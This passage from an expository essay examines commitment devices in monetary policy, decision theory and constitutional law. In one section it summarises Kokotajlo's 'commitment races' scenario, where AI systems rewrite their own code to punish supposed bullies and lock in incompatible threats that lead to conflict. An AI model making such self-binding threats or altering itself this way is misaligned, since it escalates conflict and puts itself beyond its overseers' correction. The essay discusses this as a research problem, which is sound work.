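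Society's average loss is then about −1.05, even if we count the bank's penalty for breaking the rule as a loss to society. It would be 0 if the bank could never break the rule and 1.36 if the bank had discretion. Any penalty between 2 and 50 would lead the bank to break the rule in the crisis but not in ordinary years. But whoever makes the decision must actually bear the penalty. If a government can dismiss a central banker with little harm to itself, it will use dismissal as an escape clause in ordinary years as well.

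The clause does not help with moderate shocks. If a point of surprise inflation is worth 3 one year, the bank would gain 4.5 by breaking the rule, which is less than the cost, so it keeps to the rule. A cap allows for moderate shocks but not extreme ones, which makes a case for using both. Athey and colleagues assume that central banks need an exception for rare emergencies, and ask how much freedom the banks should have the rest of the time.

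### A limit that changes as people learn

Whoever designs a cap or an escape clause needs to know roughly what shocks to expect. Brendon and Ellison (2017), in *Time-Consistently Undominated Policies*, ask what a government should do if it discovers, sixty periods into a plan, that the economy doesn't work as it had assumed. Making a new plan from scratch would break its old promises, but keeping the old plan would mean ignoring what it has learned. It could try to follow the plan it would have made at the start with this knowledge, but it has already spent sixty periods following a different one.

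One proposal is to stop looking for a plan that is best from the standpoint of one starting date. Instead, at every date the government would rule out any policy if some alternative looks better both then and at all later dates, and choose from what remains. It could then justify its choice in the sixtieth period by the same standard as in the first, and take new information into account without breaking a promise. However, the chosen policy may not be the best one from the standpoint of any date.

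*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) describes a case in which a rule that adapts to new information needs no commitment device. A company, such as an AI developer, decides how far to scale up a technology that may prove beneficial or dangerous, and it can't reverse the decision. People learn about the technology partly by using it and partly by waiting. The company may know more than the regulator, and it gives less weight to the harm, or more to the gains, than society does.

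The regulator caps the scale of the technology at each date, and the company can do as it likes below the cap. The cap is the scale the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only what it knows so far.

For example, suppose the technology is worth 1 a year to society if it is good and −2 if it is dangerous, and there is a 60% chance it is good. Launching it now is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 a year, so the regulator sets the cap at zero. A company that counts only half the harm values the launch at 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and would go ahead if it could. By next year, new evidence will have moved the chance that the technology is good to either 90% or 30%. If it is 90%, launching is worth 0.7 and the regulator lifts the cap, and if it is 30%, launching is worth −1.1 and the cap stays. In both cases, the regulator still wants to do what it said it would.

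Unlike a government that has promised not to build levees, this regulator never has to promise anything it will later regret.

The company may hold back even after the regulator lifts the cap, perhaps because it has private evidence of danger. Society should welcome this, because a danger great enough to stop a company that counts only half the harm is more than enough reason for society to want it stopped. The worst case for society is therefore a company that knows no more than the regulator, and then the outcome is as good as if the regulator were in charge. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other arrangement can guarantee a better outcome.

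They also prove that, if there are only finitely many possible scales, the adaptive cap is the only time-consistent arrangement with this guarantee. A regulator could offer the same guarantee while rewarding the company for scaling up to the cap. But the regulator would later want to withdraw the reward, because society gains when the company has reason to stop early.

Their test of time consistency is weaker than it may sound. It requires only that the regulator can never find a replacement that would do at least as well against every possible company and better against some. They assume that the regulator can see how far the company has scaled the technology and can enforce the cap, and they do not say who should set the limits. A regulator under pressure from the industry might well want to lift the cap early, and nothing in their model would stop it.

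### Reasons that others can check

Most agents have some reasons they can show to others and some they can't. In the large-shock example, where σ² is 9, suppose each shock is the sum of two unrelated parts. Anyone can check the first, such as the price of oil, but only the bank sees the second. A rule can require the bank to respond fully to the first part and ignore the second, which gives an average loss of minus half the variance of the first part.

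If the part of the shocks that can be checked has a variance of 3, the loss under the rule is −1.5, which is worse than the −2.5 under discretion. If that variance is 6, the loss is −3 and the rule is better. The rule and discretion give the same loss when it is 5, which leaves a variance of 4, or b², in the part nobody can check. So better public data can make a binding rule worth having even if the shocks are as large as before.

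Evidence that arrives after a decision can help too. Athey and colleagues discuss a 2001 model by the economist Christopher Sleet in which the public later gets an imperfect indication of what the central bank knew when it acted. If the indication is precise enough, the bank should act on its private information, and the public's trust in it afterward should depend on what the indication shows. Otherwise, the bank does better to ignore its private information.

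An agent can even benefit from giving up some control if that makes its actions easier to check. Stokey reports a result by Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe that a central bank with only its reputation to rely on should steer inflation through the exchange rate, which everyone can see, even when controlling the money supply would keep inflation somewhat steadier.

An agent can keep more discretion without losing credibility when others can check more of its reasons. If it cannot show its reasons, it has to accept a tighter limit or a penalty for making exceptions, even if those reasons are good.

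## Whether resolve alone can bind a rational agent

*Resolute choice* means carrying out a plan simply because one has adopted it. An agent capable of this would not need outside enforcement, such as the law behind an inflation cap or the bank that holds a locked savings account. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent can choose this way.

The power to bind oneself is useful wherever other people act on what they expect. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), writes that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He imagines a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and a seller who knows this but would accept $16,000 if she had to. If the buyer says he will pay no more than $16,000, she has no reason to believe him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which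 he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more, and shows her the contract. Buying at $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off than not buying, so she can sell for $16,000 or not at all.

The seller's one way out is to offer the third person a small sum to cancel the bet, noting that otherwise she will sell for $16,000 and he will collect nothing. McCallum similarly complained that contracts for central bankers move the temptation to someone else.

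Promises need the same power. Schelling notes that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. Nobody wants to be sued, but few people would lend to a company they could not sue. He also describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but he can make the promise binding only by confessing to something the kidnapper could use to blackmail him.

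Unlike a promise, a threat is something the agent hopes never to carry out. A union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents an hour would lose by striking, so the threat works only if the employer thinks the union has no choice. Once a threat has failed, both sides would like to forget it and will use any loophole to do so. Schelling therefore recommends leaving as little room for judgment as possible, which is nearly the opposite of what suits a central bank that faces unknown shocks.

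He thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves. If resolve were enough, they would have one.

### A ride home from the desert

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit also describes a case in which no commitment device is available. A man's car breaks down in the desert. The only other driver around stops, and he offers her a large reward to take him home. He can pay only when they get there. A blush or his tone of voice always gives him away when he lies, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he knows he won't pay. She can see this too, and drives off without him.

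Deciding in the desert to pay would be good for the hitchhiker, but he can't make that decision. As Parfit points out, nobody can decide to do something he knows he won't do.

Let the rescue be worth 1,000 and the payment be 100. With a driver who never misreads anyone, a traveler who would pay ends up with 900 and one who wouldn't ends up with 0. Now let the driver read intentions correctly with probability p. A payer gets his ride when she reads him correctly, so he can expect 900p. A non-payer rides free when she misreads him, so he can expect 1,000(1 − p). The payer does better if

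900p > 1,000(1 − p),

which holds when p is above 1,000/1,900, or about 0.53.

The rescuer only has to predict payment slightly better than chance. Wapner (2024) gives current estimates of 70 to 80% for the accuracy of lie detection. At 70%, someone who would pay can expect 630, and someone who wouldn't can expect 300. The required accuracy is low because the payment is small compared with the value of the rescue. It would be 67% for a payment of 500 and 91% for a payment of 900.

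The driver may also make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Suppose she is wary and picks up only 20% of payers and 10% of non-payers. Payers still expect more than non-payers, 180 compared with 100. They do better whenever her chance of picking up a payer is more than a ninth higher than her chance of picking up a non-payer.

### A million dollars for an intention

The driver has earned her money, and that may be why paying her seems sensible. Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) removes this complication. A billionaire offers someone $1 million if, at midnight tonight, he intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make him painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether he has the intention. If he does, the money will be in his account by ten in the morning, hours before he is due to drink, and he is then free to change his mind.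 The contract forbids him to arrange a penalty for not drinking, hire a hypnotist or make himself forget the terms.

The billionaire will pay the million dollars if the man intends at midnight to drink the toxin, whether or not he later drinks it. Most people would drink it for that sum, but by the afternoon the money is either in the account or not, and drinking will only make the man ill. He can foresee this, so he expects not to drink and can't intend to at midnight. He can't get around this by planning to form the intention and drop it after midnight, because that is a plan not to drink.

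Kavka concludes that people can't intend whatever they like, because reasons for acting limit what they can intend, just as evidence limits what they can believe. The man would get a million dollars for intending to drink the toxin, but he has no reason to drink it. Kavka allows that a promise to oneself might work for "strange people" who take pride in never releasing themselves from such promises.

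### Ruling out plans that will fail

Strotz's consistent planner, who rules out any plan he would later abandon, would leave the money alone. Philosophers call his approach *sophisticated choice*. In the desert, it rules out the plan to ride home and pay, so the traveler has to stay where he is unless he can find a commitment device. If a bond that guaranteed his payment cost 50, he would buy it and end up with 850.

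The case for this view is that once the traveler reaches his front door, nothing he does can affect the rescue. A second man at the next door might have the same wants and the same money but have got home without promising anyone anything. If neither man cares about promises for their own sake, it is hard to see why only the first has a reason to give away 100. Elster had another reason to think that only devices work. According to Verbeek, Elster defined preferring one option to another as choosing it when both are available, which makes it impossible to choose against one's own preference. Verbeek rejects this definition because a preference can also be a judgment about which option is better.

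Parfit makes sophisticated choice less bleak by pointing out that changing one's own character is also an act. A self-interested man who could make himself trustworthy before driving into the desert ought to do so. Parfit would call it irrational for him to pay the driver later, even though it would have been rational to become someone who pays.

### Judging the method instead of the act

The philosopher David Gauthier thought this verdict made no sense. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he contrasts an agent that always chooses the act best for itself with a *constrained maximizer*, which keeps mutually beneficial agreements as long as it expects the others to keep them too.

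Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, describes two bank robbers who each face two years in prison for illegal guns. The prosecutor offers to take a year off each robber's sentence in exchange for evidence that would add ten years to the other's. Each does better by giving evidence whatever the other does, so both give it and serve eleven years. Two constrained maximizers who could recognize each other would keep quiet and serve two years each.

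Gauthier concluded that we should judge a way of making decisions by how well it serves the agent, and judge each act by whether it follows from the best one. Edward McClennen, who developed the theory of resolute choice, reached a similar view. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993), he argues that people who follow the standard theory can treat rules only as rough guides, and so end up with a second-best outcome.

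The walker can avoid his favorite bar by taking a detour home, which is worth 4 to him by his preferences at the office and 2 by his preferences at the door of the bar. If he could walk past the bar instead, he would get 5 and 3, so both selves do better under resolve than under the detour. On McClennen's account, as Adrian Piper describes it in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, this gives the later self an incentive to honor the plan. But by the time the walker reaches the door, he can no longer take the detour, and his choice is between walking past, worth 3, and going into the bar, worth 5.

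Gauthier and McClennen both accept that the man in Kavka's puzzle should drink the toxin. He will be ill for a day but a million dollars richer than someone who would never drink it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) notes that many philosophers find this conclusion so implausible that they count it against the theory.

MacIntosh (2022) discusses another possibility, that a rational agent should revise its aims and come to care more about keeping promises than about what it originally wanted. If the man in the desert did this, he would be glad to pay. MacIntosh expects many philosophers to call the revision bad faith, and thinks they are wrong. But the agent must be able to change what it cares about when convenient, and the man may not be able to.

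### Leaving a settled question closed

Michael Bratman, a philosopher who studies planning, defends a more modest kind of resolve. People have little time and make mistakes, so they settle some questions in advance and don't reopen them without good reason. Verbeek applies this to the walker, who can think clearly at the office and has grounds to distrust his judgment when his friends are shouting from the bar, so he should keep walking if he has learned nothing new.

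This also helps decide which self to obey. Verbeek describes an eleven-year-old boy who thinks girls are disgusting but has noticed that older boys change their minds. The boy shouldn't vow to avoid girls for life, because he has no reason to think his judgment will be worse at sixteen.

The philosopher Richard Holton uses the term *resolution* for an intention formed to withstand a later temptation. He observes that temptation often changes what people judge to be best as well as what they want. If the walker reconsiders at the door, he may sincerely conclude that tonight is a good night for a beer. He does better not to reconsider, and he then never acts against his present judgment, because he hasn't formed a new one.

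Bratman also asks whether the agent would regret abandoning the plan. In a thought experiment by Warren Quinn, a man wears a device that passes electric current through his body. The device has a thousand settings. Each week he can raise it by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never lower it again. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so another step always looks worth taking, yet the highest settings are agony. If he plans to stop at setting 15 but breaks the plan whenever one more step looks good, he will end up in agony and regret it, so he should stop at 15.

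Someone who wins Kavka's million and then doesn't drink the toxin will have no such regret, and Bratman doesn't think he should drink it. The traveler who keeps his 100 won't regret it either, unless his conscience troubles him. So this approach supports resolve against a change of preference but gives little help when the problem is other people's forecasts. It also offers less to more capable agents. A man who has a whole afternoon to think about the toxin, and no reason to distrust his judgment, can't justify drinking it as a way to avoid a last-minute mistake.

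A common objection to all these views is that people can't give themselves a reason to do something merely by deciding to do it. If they could, anyone could make a foolish act sensible by resolving to do it. John Broome answers that a decision creates only a requirement to carry it out or give it up. That seems too weak to bind the walker, who could meet the requirement by giving up his decision at the door. Verbeek replies that decisions do sometimes create reasons. A mother with one treat and two equally deserving children decides that Peter will get it if a coin lands heads and Jane if it lands tails. It lands tails, so giving the treat to Peter would now be unfair. But her decision gave Jane a claim to the treat, while the walker's decision gives nobody a claim unless his earlier self counts as another person.

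### Choosing a policy

Some theorists interested in artificial intelligence have proposed that a rational agent should choose policies instead of single acts. Wei Dai put forward *updateless decision theory* in 2009, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a related proposal, *functional decision theory*, in 2017.

Under functional decision theory, the traveler at his front door asks what follows if his reasoning leads him to pay. The driver was trying to predict the result of that same reasoning, so his answer bears on her forecast in the desert as well as on what he does now. He can expect 900p if his reasoning ends in paying and 1,000(1 − p) if it doesn't, so he pays if p is above 0.53. The calculation is the same as before, but here it is his reason for paying, whereas on Parfit's view it was only a reason to wish he were a different sort of person. He pays because paying is the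 best policy, so he doesn't need a device to make him do it.

He also has no reason to pay a driver who picks people up at random, or one who judges them by their accents, because her decision doesn't depend on his reasoning.

An updateless agent chooses the policy that looked best before it learned which situation it would be in. Suppose an honest person tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she will give the agent 10,000, but only if she predicts that it would have paid her 100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and she asks for the 100. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950, so the agent pays, even though it now knows it will get nothing back.

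Both theories depend on what would be true if a piece of reasoning had come out differently. For a fixed calculation, this is like asking what would follow if 7 × 8 were 54, and there is no generally accepted way to answer such questions.

### Dying for a coconut

Nearly all of these views require an agent, at least sometimes, to carry out a plan even though another act would now be better for the agent. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argues that the usefulness of the plan, or of the disposition behind it, isn't enough to make this rational.

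Two men share a desert island, and neither can hide his intentions. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb, in order to make the other his slave. The other can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and he manages it. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. On Gauthier's original view, it is rational to act on a disposition if it was reasonable to acquire it, so the second man should refuse and die. Gauthier accepted this. ("We are unmoved," he wrote.)

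He later changed the test, so that the agent must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. Under this test, the islander may hand over the coconut, but the traveler must still pay, because he ends up with 900 and would have had 0 if he had never been trustworthy. But Parfit supposes that ignoring threats once saved the islander's life. In that case, acquiring the disposition did make his life go better, so the new test again requires him to die rather than hand over the coconut, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach.

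Gauthier could ask instead whether the disposition is worth having now. That would save the islander, but it would also excuse the traveler from paying, because the trustworthiness that was useful to him in the desert only costs him 100 once he is home.

In Parfit's other main example, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, seeing that threats no longer work on him, gives up. Taking the drug was rational, but under its influence the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replies that such acts are useful because they convince the robber. Parfit answers that we can suppose the robber saw the man take the drug and knew what it did, in which case burning the manuscripts achieves nothing.

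Gauthier also argues that people will do better if they accept his view of rationality. Parfit replies that this would make the view useful to believe, and that a useful belief can be false. If a demon rewarded people for believing that only someone called Bertie who wears a pink bow tie can act rationally, they would have a good reason to believe it, but it wouldn't be true.

These objections seem to defeat the claim that any act is rational if it comes from a useful disposition. Functional and updateless decision theory don't depend on that claim, but they face a similar problem. Suppose that giving in to threats would invite more of them, for a total loss of 100, while a policy of ignoring them carries one chance in a thousand of losing 10,000. The average loss from ignoring them is only 10, so an agent that chooses by policy will ignore them, and once in a thousand times it will lose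 10,000 over something as minor as a coconut. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether we judge the agent by all the situations it might have faced or by the one it is in, and neither side has found an argument that persuades the other.

Parfit and Gauthier disagree less about what an agent should be like. Parfit accepts that the traveler should become trustworthy if he can. Gauthier doubted that people could intend to do something they believed would be irrational, and Kavka's puzzle supports him. Parfit thinks they sometimes can, but that it may take drugs or hypnosis. If it does, the traveler still needs a precommitment device, though it acts on his mind instead of his finances.

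### Resolve that others can see

Like the teacher's commitment to her exam, the traveler's resolve helps him only if someone else knows about it. If the driver can only guess whether he will pay, a traveler who would pay can expect 450 and one who wouldn't can expect 500, so his resolve leaves him 50 worse off.

An agent would do better still to seem trustworthy without being so. Gauthier answered in 1986 that people are *translucent*, meaning that others can't read them perfectly but can do better than guess. He later gave up the claim that we can't deceive others, and Parfit thinks his argument fails without it. If people could fake trustworthiness at will, the only reasons left to be trustworthy would be ones such as peace of mind.

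A device is often easier to show than a resolution. The house buyer can hand the seller a contract, but the traveler can only say that he means it, and a liar would say the same. If the bond that costs 50 would convince any driver, it is worth 850 to him, while resolve is worth 900p. He should buy the bond unless p is above 0.94. Even an agent that is perfectly capable of resolve may therefore want to be tied, because other people can see the rope. (A long record of kept promises can also make resolve visible, and a program might let others read its code, but the driver has only a face to go by.)

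### Threats and the race to commit

An agent that can bind itself by resolve can bind itself to threats as easily as to promises. Schelling imagines a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. When a buyer and seller bargain there, whoever first says "$16,000, cross my heart" wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. But if they bargain by letter, both may sign incompatible binding demands before either letter arrives, making a sale impossible.

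Suppose two people have 100 to divide. If neither commits, they split it equally. If only one commits to taking 80, the other accepts 20. If both commit to 80, both get nothing. Let q be the chance that the other person has committed. Committing yields 80(1 − q) on average and holding back yields 20q + 50(1 − q), so committing is better as long as q is below 0.6. If the two are alike and neither can see what the other has done, the stable outcome is for each to commit 60% of the time. Both then commit and get nothing 36% of the time, and each averages 32 instead of the 50 they would get if neither could commit. The power to commit therefore benefits a person who alone has it, but can leave both worse off when both have it.

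Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, fears that advanced AI systems could be trapped in a race to make commitments. In his account, agents that choose only by expected consequences will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to any threat they believe, so each wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to. What each agent knows when it commits matters more than clock time, because an agent can't give in to a commitment it hasn't heard of. Schelling likewise thought that a bargainer who can't receive messages may have the advantage.

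In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about bargaining and then alter themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above a particular mathematical standard of fairness as bullying, and the other uses a slightly different standard. Years later they meet and end up at war over the difference, although neither set out to threaten anybody.

Kokotajlo argues that even capable systems that see this coming may commit before they are wise enough to do it well, because each gains by committing sooner, even though all would gain by thinking longer first. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but people can't make themselves vengeful for life at will, and a machine might only need to change its code. He isn't certain that the problem is big, and he offers no experiments.

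The problem affects the claim that an updateless agent never needs to be bound. Kokotajlo describes becoming updateless as making a great many commitments at once. An agent that does so early fixes its policies while it knows little, but one that waits may find that others have already committed. Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) recognizes that AI systems able to commit credibly might benefit by agreeing to cooperate only with others bound by the same policy, but might also lock in demands that can't all be met.

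Attempts at a solution have had mixed success. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed one for artificial superintelligence (ASI), but its author soon reported a possibly fatal flaw in the argument. This left the narrower hope that a slight conflict between two commitments need not grow into a disaster.

In 2013, Yudkowsky had suggested limiting the damage by having an agent sometimes accept a demand it considers unfair, but rarely enough that the other agent gains nothing by making it. Suppose each of two agents thinks it deserves 55 out of 100. When the first demands 55, the second thinks the first deserves only 45, so it accepts with a probability just under 45/55, or 82%. The first can then expect slightly less than the 45 it could have had by asking for that amount, and they still reach a deal most of the time. If each thought it deserved 90, the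 probability would fall to 11%.

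## Law as a commitment device

A contract can serve as a commitment device because a court, which has no stake in the deal, can make breaking it expensive. Schelling imagines bargainers who can bind themselves by saying "cross my heart", but real bargainers usually have to sign a contract. Barro observes that people in private business look for the best form of contract, and would find it unusual to leave everyone free to do as they liked later.

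### What a court adds to a promise

Suppose a bakery wants an oven worth 180 to it. A builder can make one for 70 and asks for 100 in advance. The bakery would gain 80 from the deal and the builder 30. But once the builder has the money, he would be 70 better off not making the oven. The bakery can see this, so it doesn't order, however sincere he sounds.

If the bakery can sue, a court will normally award damages equal to what the promise was worth to the bakery, here 180. Making the oven for 70 then costs the builder less than paying damages, so the bakery can safely order it.

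Damages hold the builder to his promise only when keeping it costs him less than paying them. If the price of steel rises and the oven will cost him 150, he will still make it. If it will cost him 200, he will pay the 180 in damages instead, and the bakery will be as well off as if it had the oven. A contract of this kind therefore has an escape clause, much like the one Lohmann proposed for central banks. Whoever uses it must compensate the other side for its loss, and nobody has to list the possible emergencies in advance.

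The threat of damages can work even if courts are unreliable. Let r be the chance that the bakery sues and wins. The builder expects to pay 180r for breaking his promise, so he makes the oven if r is above 70/180, or about 39%. But the bakery must be willing to sue. If a lawsuit would cost it 200, it won't, and the builder knows this. Damages also do little to deter a builder who has spent the money and owns nothing else. People who deal with someone like that ask for collateral or a deposit, which they can keep without collecting anything from him.

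Money is sometimes a poor substitute for the thing promised, so if a landowner agrees to sell a piece of land and then refuses, a court may order him to hand it over. Courts can also demand documents and question witnesses, which lets them check some excuses that the other party could not.

Contracts are much less useful against one's own changes of mind. If the walker promises a friend to stay out of his favorite bar and then goes in, the friend loses nothing, so there is no harm for damages to cover. The two could agree on a large fine, but English and American courts may refuse to enforce a fine out of all proportion to the friend's interest in the promise. The friend can also let him off. The smokers' contract avoided these problems because the bank already had their money.

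### Lending to a king

Governments sign contracts too, but a government may control the judges and can often change the law. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) examines how England dealt with this problem in the seventeenth century, and argues that a rule has very different effects when the ruler can easily revise it than when he can't.

The early Stuart kings were poor credit risks. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for a year at 10%. When the year was up, he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. He then paid them no interest for several years. In 1624 the Crown cut the rate to 8%, and it did not repay the principal until 1628. James also offered the title of baronet for £1,095, promising to sell only a fixed number. Once the first buyers had paid, he had good reason to sell more, and by 1622 the price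 had fallen to £220.

English law did not stop such behavior. Parliament banned most royal grants of monopoly in 1624, but the Crown found ways around the ban. Judges served at the king's pleasure, and the Stuarts dismissed chief justices who ruled against them.

A king who wants to borrow again has some reason to repay, but North and Weingast argue that this wasn't enough, because wars made kings impatient. Suppose a king owes 110, and keeping his lenders' trust would be worth 20 a year to him, starting next year. If his discount factor δ is 0.9, that trust is worth 180 today, so he repays. If an invasion threatens his throne and δ falls to 0.5, the trust is worth only 20, so he keeps the money. He is also more likely to default if he finds another lender. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews after Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale.

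In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament's leaders replaced James II with William III and Mary II. From then on, North and Weingast argue, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan. Judges kept their posts unless they committed a crime or both houses voted to remove them. Parliament earmarked new taxes to pay the interest on each long-term loan. In 1694 it allowed the subscribers to one loan to form the Bank of England, which could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's approval. If the government had stopped paying interest to the Bank, the Bank would have had to stop its own payments, so it could not have kept lending.

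Parliament's motives were no nobler than the king's, so it too could have broken promises. North and Weingast think the division of power discouraged this. Only the Crown could propose spending, only Parliament could authorize it, and independent courts could obstruct either institution. Members of Parliament also represented people with wealth to protect.

North and Weingast's main evidence is that lenders lent the government much more after 1688. In 1688 the government owed about £1 million, or 2 to 3% of a year's national output. By 1697, after a war with France, it owed nearly £17 million, about 40% of output.

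| | Government debt | Yearly spending | Interest on new loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1.0 million | £1.8 million | 6–30%, short loans only |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | £7.9 million | 6.3% |
| 1720 | £54.0 million | £6.0 million | 5% (1721) |
| 1740 | £47.4 million | £6.2 million | 3% (1739) |

The first long-term loan, in 1693, paid 14%. If a borrower wants much more money and nothing else changes, lenders should charge more. But the rate fell while the debt grew, and North and Weingast conclude that lenders must have thought default less likely.

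### What the interest rates can show

The economic historian Gregory Clark tested the broader claim that the Revolution made private property safer. *Property Rights* (2016), a chapter by the political scientist Gary Cox, sets out Clark's 1996 argument. Investors who fear confiscation demand a higher return, so returns should have fallen after 1688 if property had become safer. Clark collected the returns on land, houses, tithes and private bonds that charities owned between 1540 and 1837. He found no link between these returns and any political event of the seventeenth century, and concluded that private property had been secure since at least 1600. Stephen Quinn's study of a London banker's loans suggests that the Revolution raised the interest private borrowers paid, perhaps because they had to compete with the government for money.

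In *1688 and all that*, Hodgson (2016) argues that property rights had been reasonably secure since the thirteenth century, at least for the wealthy. The larger obstacle to growth, he argues, was that many families could not easily sell or mortgage their land.

Clark's findings are strong evidence against a general improvement in property rights, but weaker evidence about public debt. A king can leave most landowners alone and still cheat his lenders, which is roughly what the early Stuarts did.

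Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, challenge the evidence on public debt. They find that Britain's interest rates moved with Dutch rates and stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars and instability. Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well. They conclude that financial markets don't reward institutional reforms in the short run.

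Some of North and Weingast's own figures also suggest that credibility can't explain the whole decline in the interest rates Britain paid. Two loans became law in March 1694, one at 14% and the other at 8%. Both were made under the same constitution, but subscribers to the 8% loan also got to found the Bank of England. Around 1688, Holland was a much safer borrower than Britain and paid 4%, yet Britain paid only 3% in the 1730s. Even a perfectly trustworthy British government could hardly have expected to pay less than Holland in 1688, so interest rates in general must have fallen by the 1730s.

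The growth of the debt is harder to explain away. Within nine years, lenders trusted the new government with seventeen times as much money, even though James II was still alive and might have returned to disown the debt. But the new taxes may have reassured them at least as much as the new limits on the king, because Parliament had agreed to give the government enough revenue to make default less necessary.

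Pincus and Robinson, in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, agree that 1688 was a turning point but deny that new formal rules made it one. The Declaration of Rights said only that Parliament should meet "frequently", while a statute from Edward III's reign had already required it to meet every year. In 1641 Parliament had abolished the courts that enforced royal decrees, and it had audited royal spending well before 1688. They argue that Parliament had gained the power to enforce laws that already existed.

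In *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, Cox (2012) still thinks that constitutional reforms mattered, but identifies different ones from those North and Weingast stressed. He argues in a later book, *Marketing Sovereign Promises*, that the state's promises became believable after 1688 partly because officials lost their legal discretion over whether to keep them. Parliament also tightened its hold on the king. Hodgson notes, for example, that in 1690 it replaced most of the revenues that kings had received for life with grants that expired, so William had to keep asking Parliament for more.

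The theory of commitment doesn't depend much on which account of the causes is right. On any of them, legal wording that had done little under the Stuarts restrained later kings once someone who would lose from a breach had the power to prevent or punish it.

### The gold clauses

In the United States, the Gold Standard Act of 1900 fixed the value of the dollar in gold, at $20.67 an ounce. Many bonds, including the government's own, had a *gold clause*, which required repayment in gold coin of the weight used when the bond was issued, or its equivalent. If the government later made the dollar worth less gold, the lender would receive more dollars.

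In April 1933, during the Great Depression, President Franklin Roosevelt ordered people to hand over most of their gold. In June Congress canceled gold clauses in both existing and new contracts. In January 1934 Roosevelt raised the price of gold to $35 an ounce. A lender with a $1,000 bond should have received about $1,693 under the gold clause but got $1,000. Barro remarks that the existence of a law had not been adequate protection.

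Bondholders sued, and in February 1935 the Supreme Court upheld the cancellation of gold clauses in private contracts. In *Perry v. United States*, which concerned a government bond, most of the justices agreed that Congress had no power to cancel the government's own promise. But the court also ruled that the bondholder had not shown any loss, because he could not legally have kept the gold or sold it abroad. He therefore received nothing extra. Later that year Congress withdrew its consent to further lawsuits of this kind.

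There was a good case for what Roosevelt did. Consumer prices had fallen by about a quarter since 1929, so debts were already much heavier in real terms, and enforcing the clauses would have added another 69% to what borrowers owed in dollars. Nobody had foreseen a depression on this scale. But lenders had asked for the gold clause to protect themselves if the dollar lost value for any reason, and a clause that applies only when the government has no strong reason to break it gives them little protection.

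A statute binds a government only as far as the statute is hard to repeal. Repealing an American law takes a majority in both houses of Congress and normally the president's signature. Suppose each of the three has a 20% chance in a given year of wanting to cancel a debt. If their wishes are unrelated, all three will want to cancel it in only 0.8% of years (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If a crisis moves them all in the same direction, all three will want to cancel it in 20% of years, and requiring three approvals protects the debt no better than requiring one.

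Lenders were safer in eighteenth-century Britain than in the United States in 1933, although British laws were formally no harder to repeal. Parliament could change any of them by an ordinary vote, but a default would have needed the votes of people who stood to lose from it. In 1933 the president and Congress wanted to relieve debtors, and bondholders had no veto.

### The official who cannot prove good intentions

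The bakery, the king's lenders and the bondholders all had to worry about a borrower or seller who would later gain by breaking a promise. *The Credible Executive* (Posner and Vermeule, 2007) discusses a president who has no such temptation and would use any extra powers for the public good. Voters can't see his motives, and a president who wanted to abuse those powers would make the same speeches, so voters may refuse him powers that they would like a good president to have. Posner and Vermeule think that refusing powers to a good president is as serious a danger as trusting a bad one, though legal scholars have written far more about trusting bad presidents.

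Suppose emergency powers would bring the public 10 units of benefit under a well-meaning president and 20 units of harm under a bad one. If 60% of presidents are well-meaning, the average value of granting the powers is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so voters refuse. They then miss out on the 10-unit benefit whenever the president is well-meaning.

One of Posner and Vermeule's remedies is strict liability for abuses, under which the government or its officials must pay for the harm whether or not anyone was at fault. Suppose the powers are worth 4 to any president, and a well-meaning president expects liability to cost him 1, for honest mistakes, while a bad one expects it to cost him 8. Only the well-meaning president will accept the powers on these terms. Voters can then grant the powers to whoever accepts the liability, and the average value to the public rises from 0 to 6.

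If the liability were only a third as large, a bad president would expect to pay less than 3 and would accept too, so acceptance would not show that a president is well-meaning. If it were five times as large, even a well-meaning president would expect to pay 5 and would refuse.

The well-meaning president in this example behaves the same way with or without the legal limit. He accepts it because someone with worse intentions would lose too much by doing so. In Barro and Gordon's model, by contrast, the public knows the central bank's aims exactly, and the bank needs a rule to change what it will do. Law can both reveal intentions and change behavior, but a penalty large enough for one purpose may be too small for the other.

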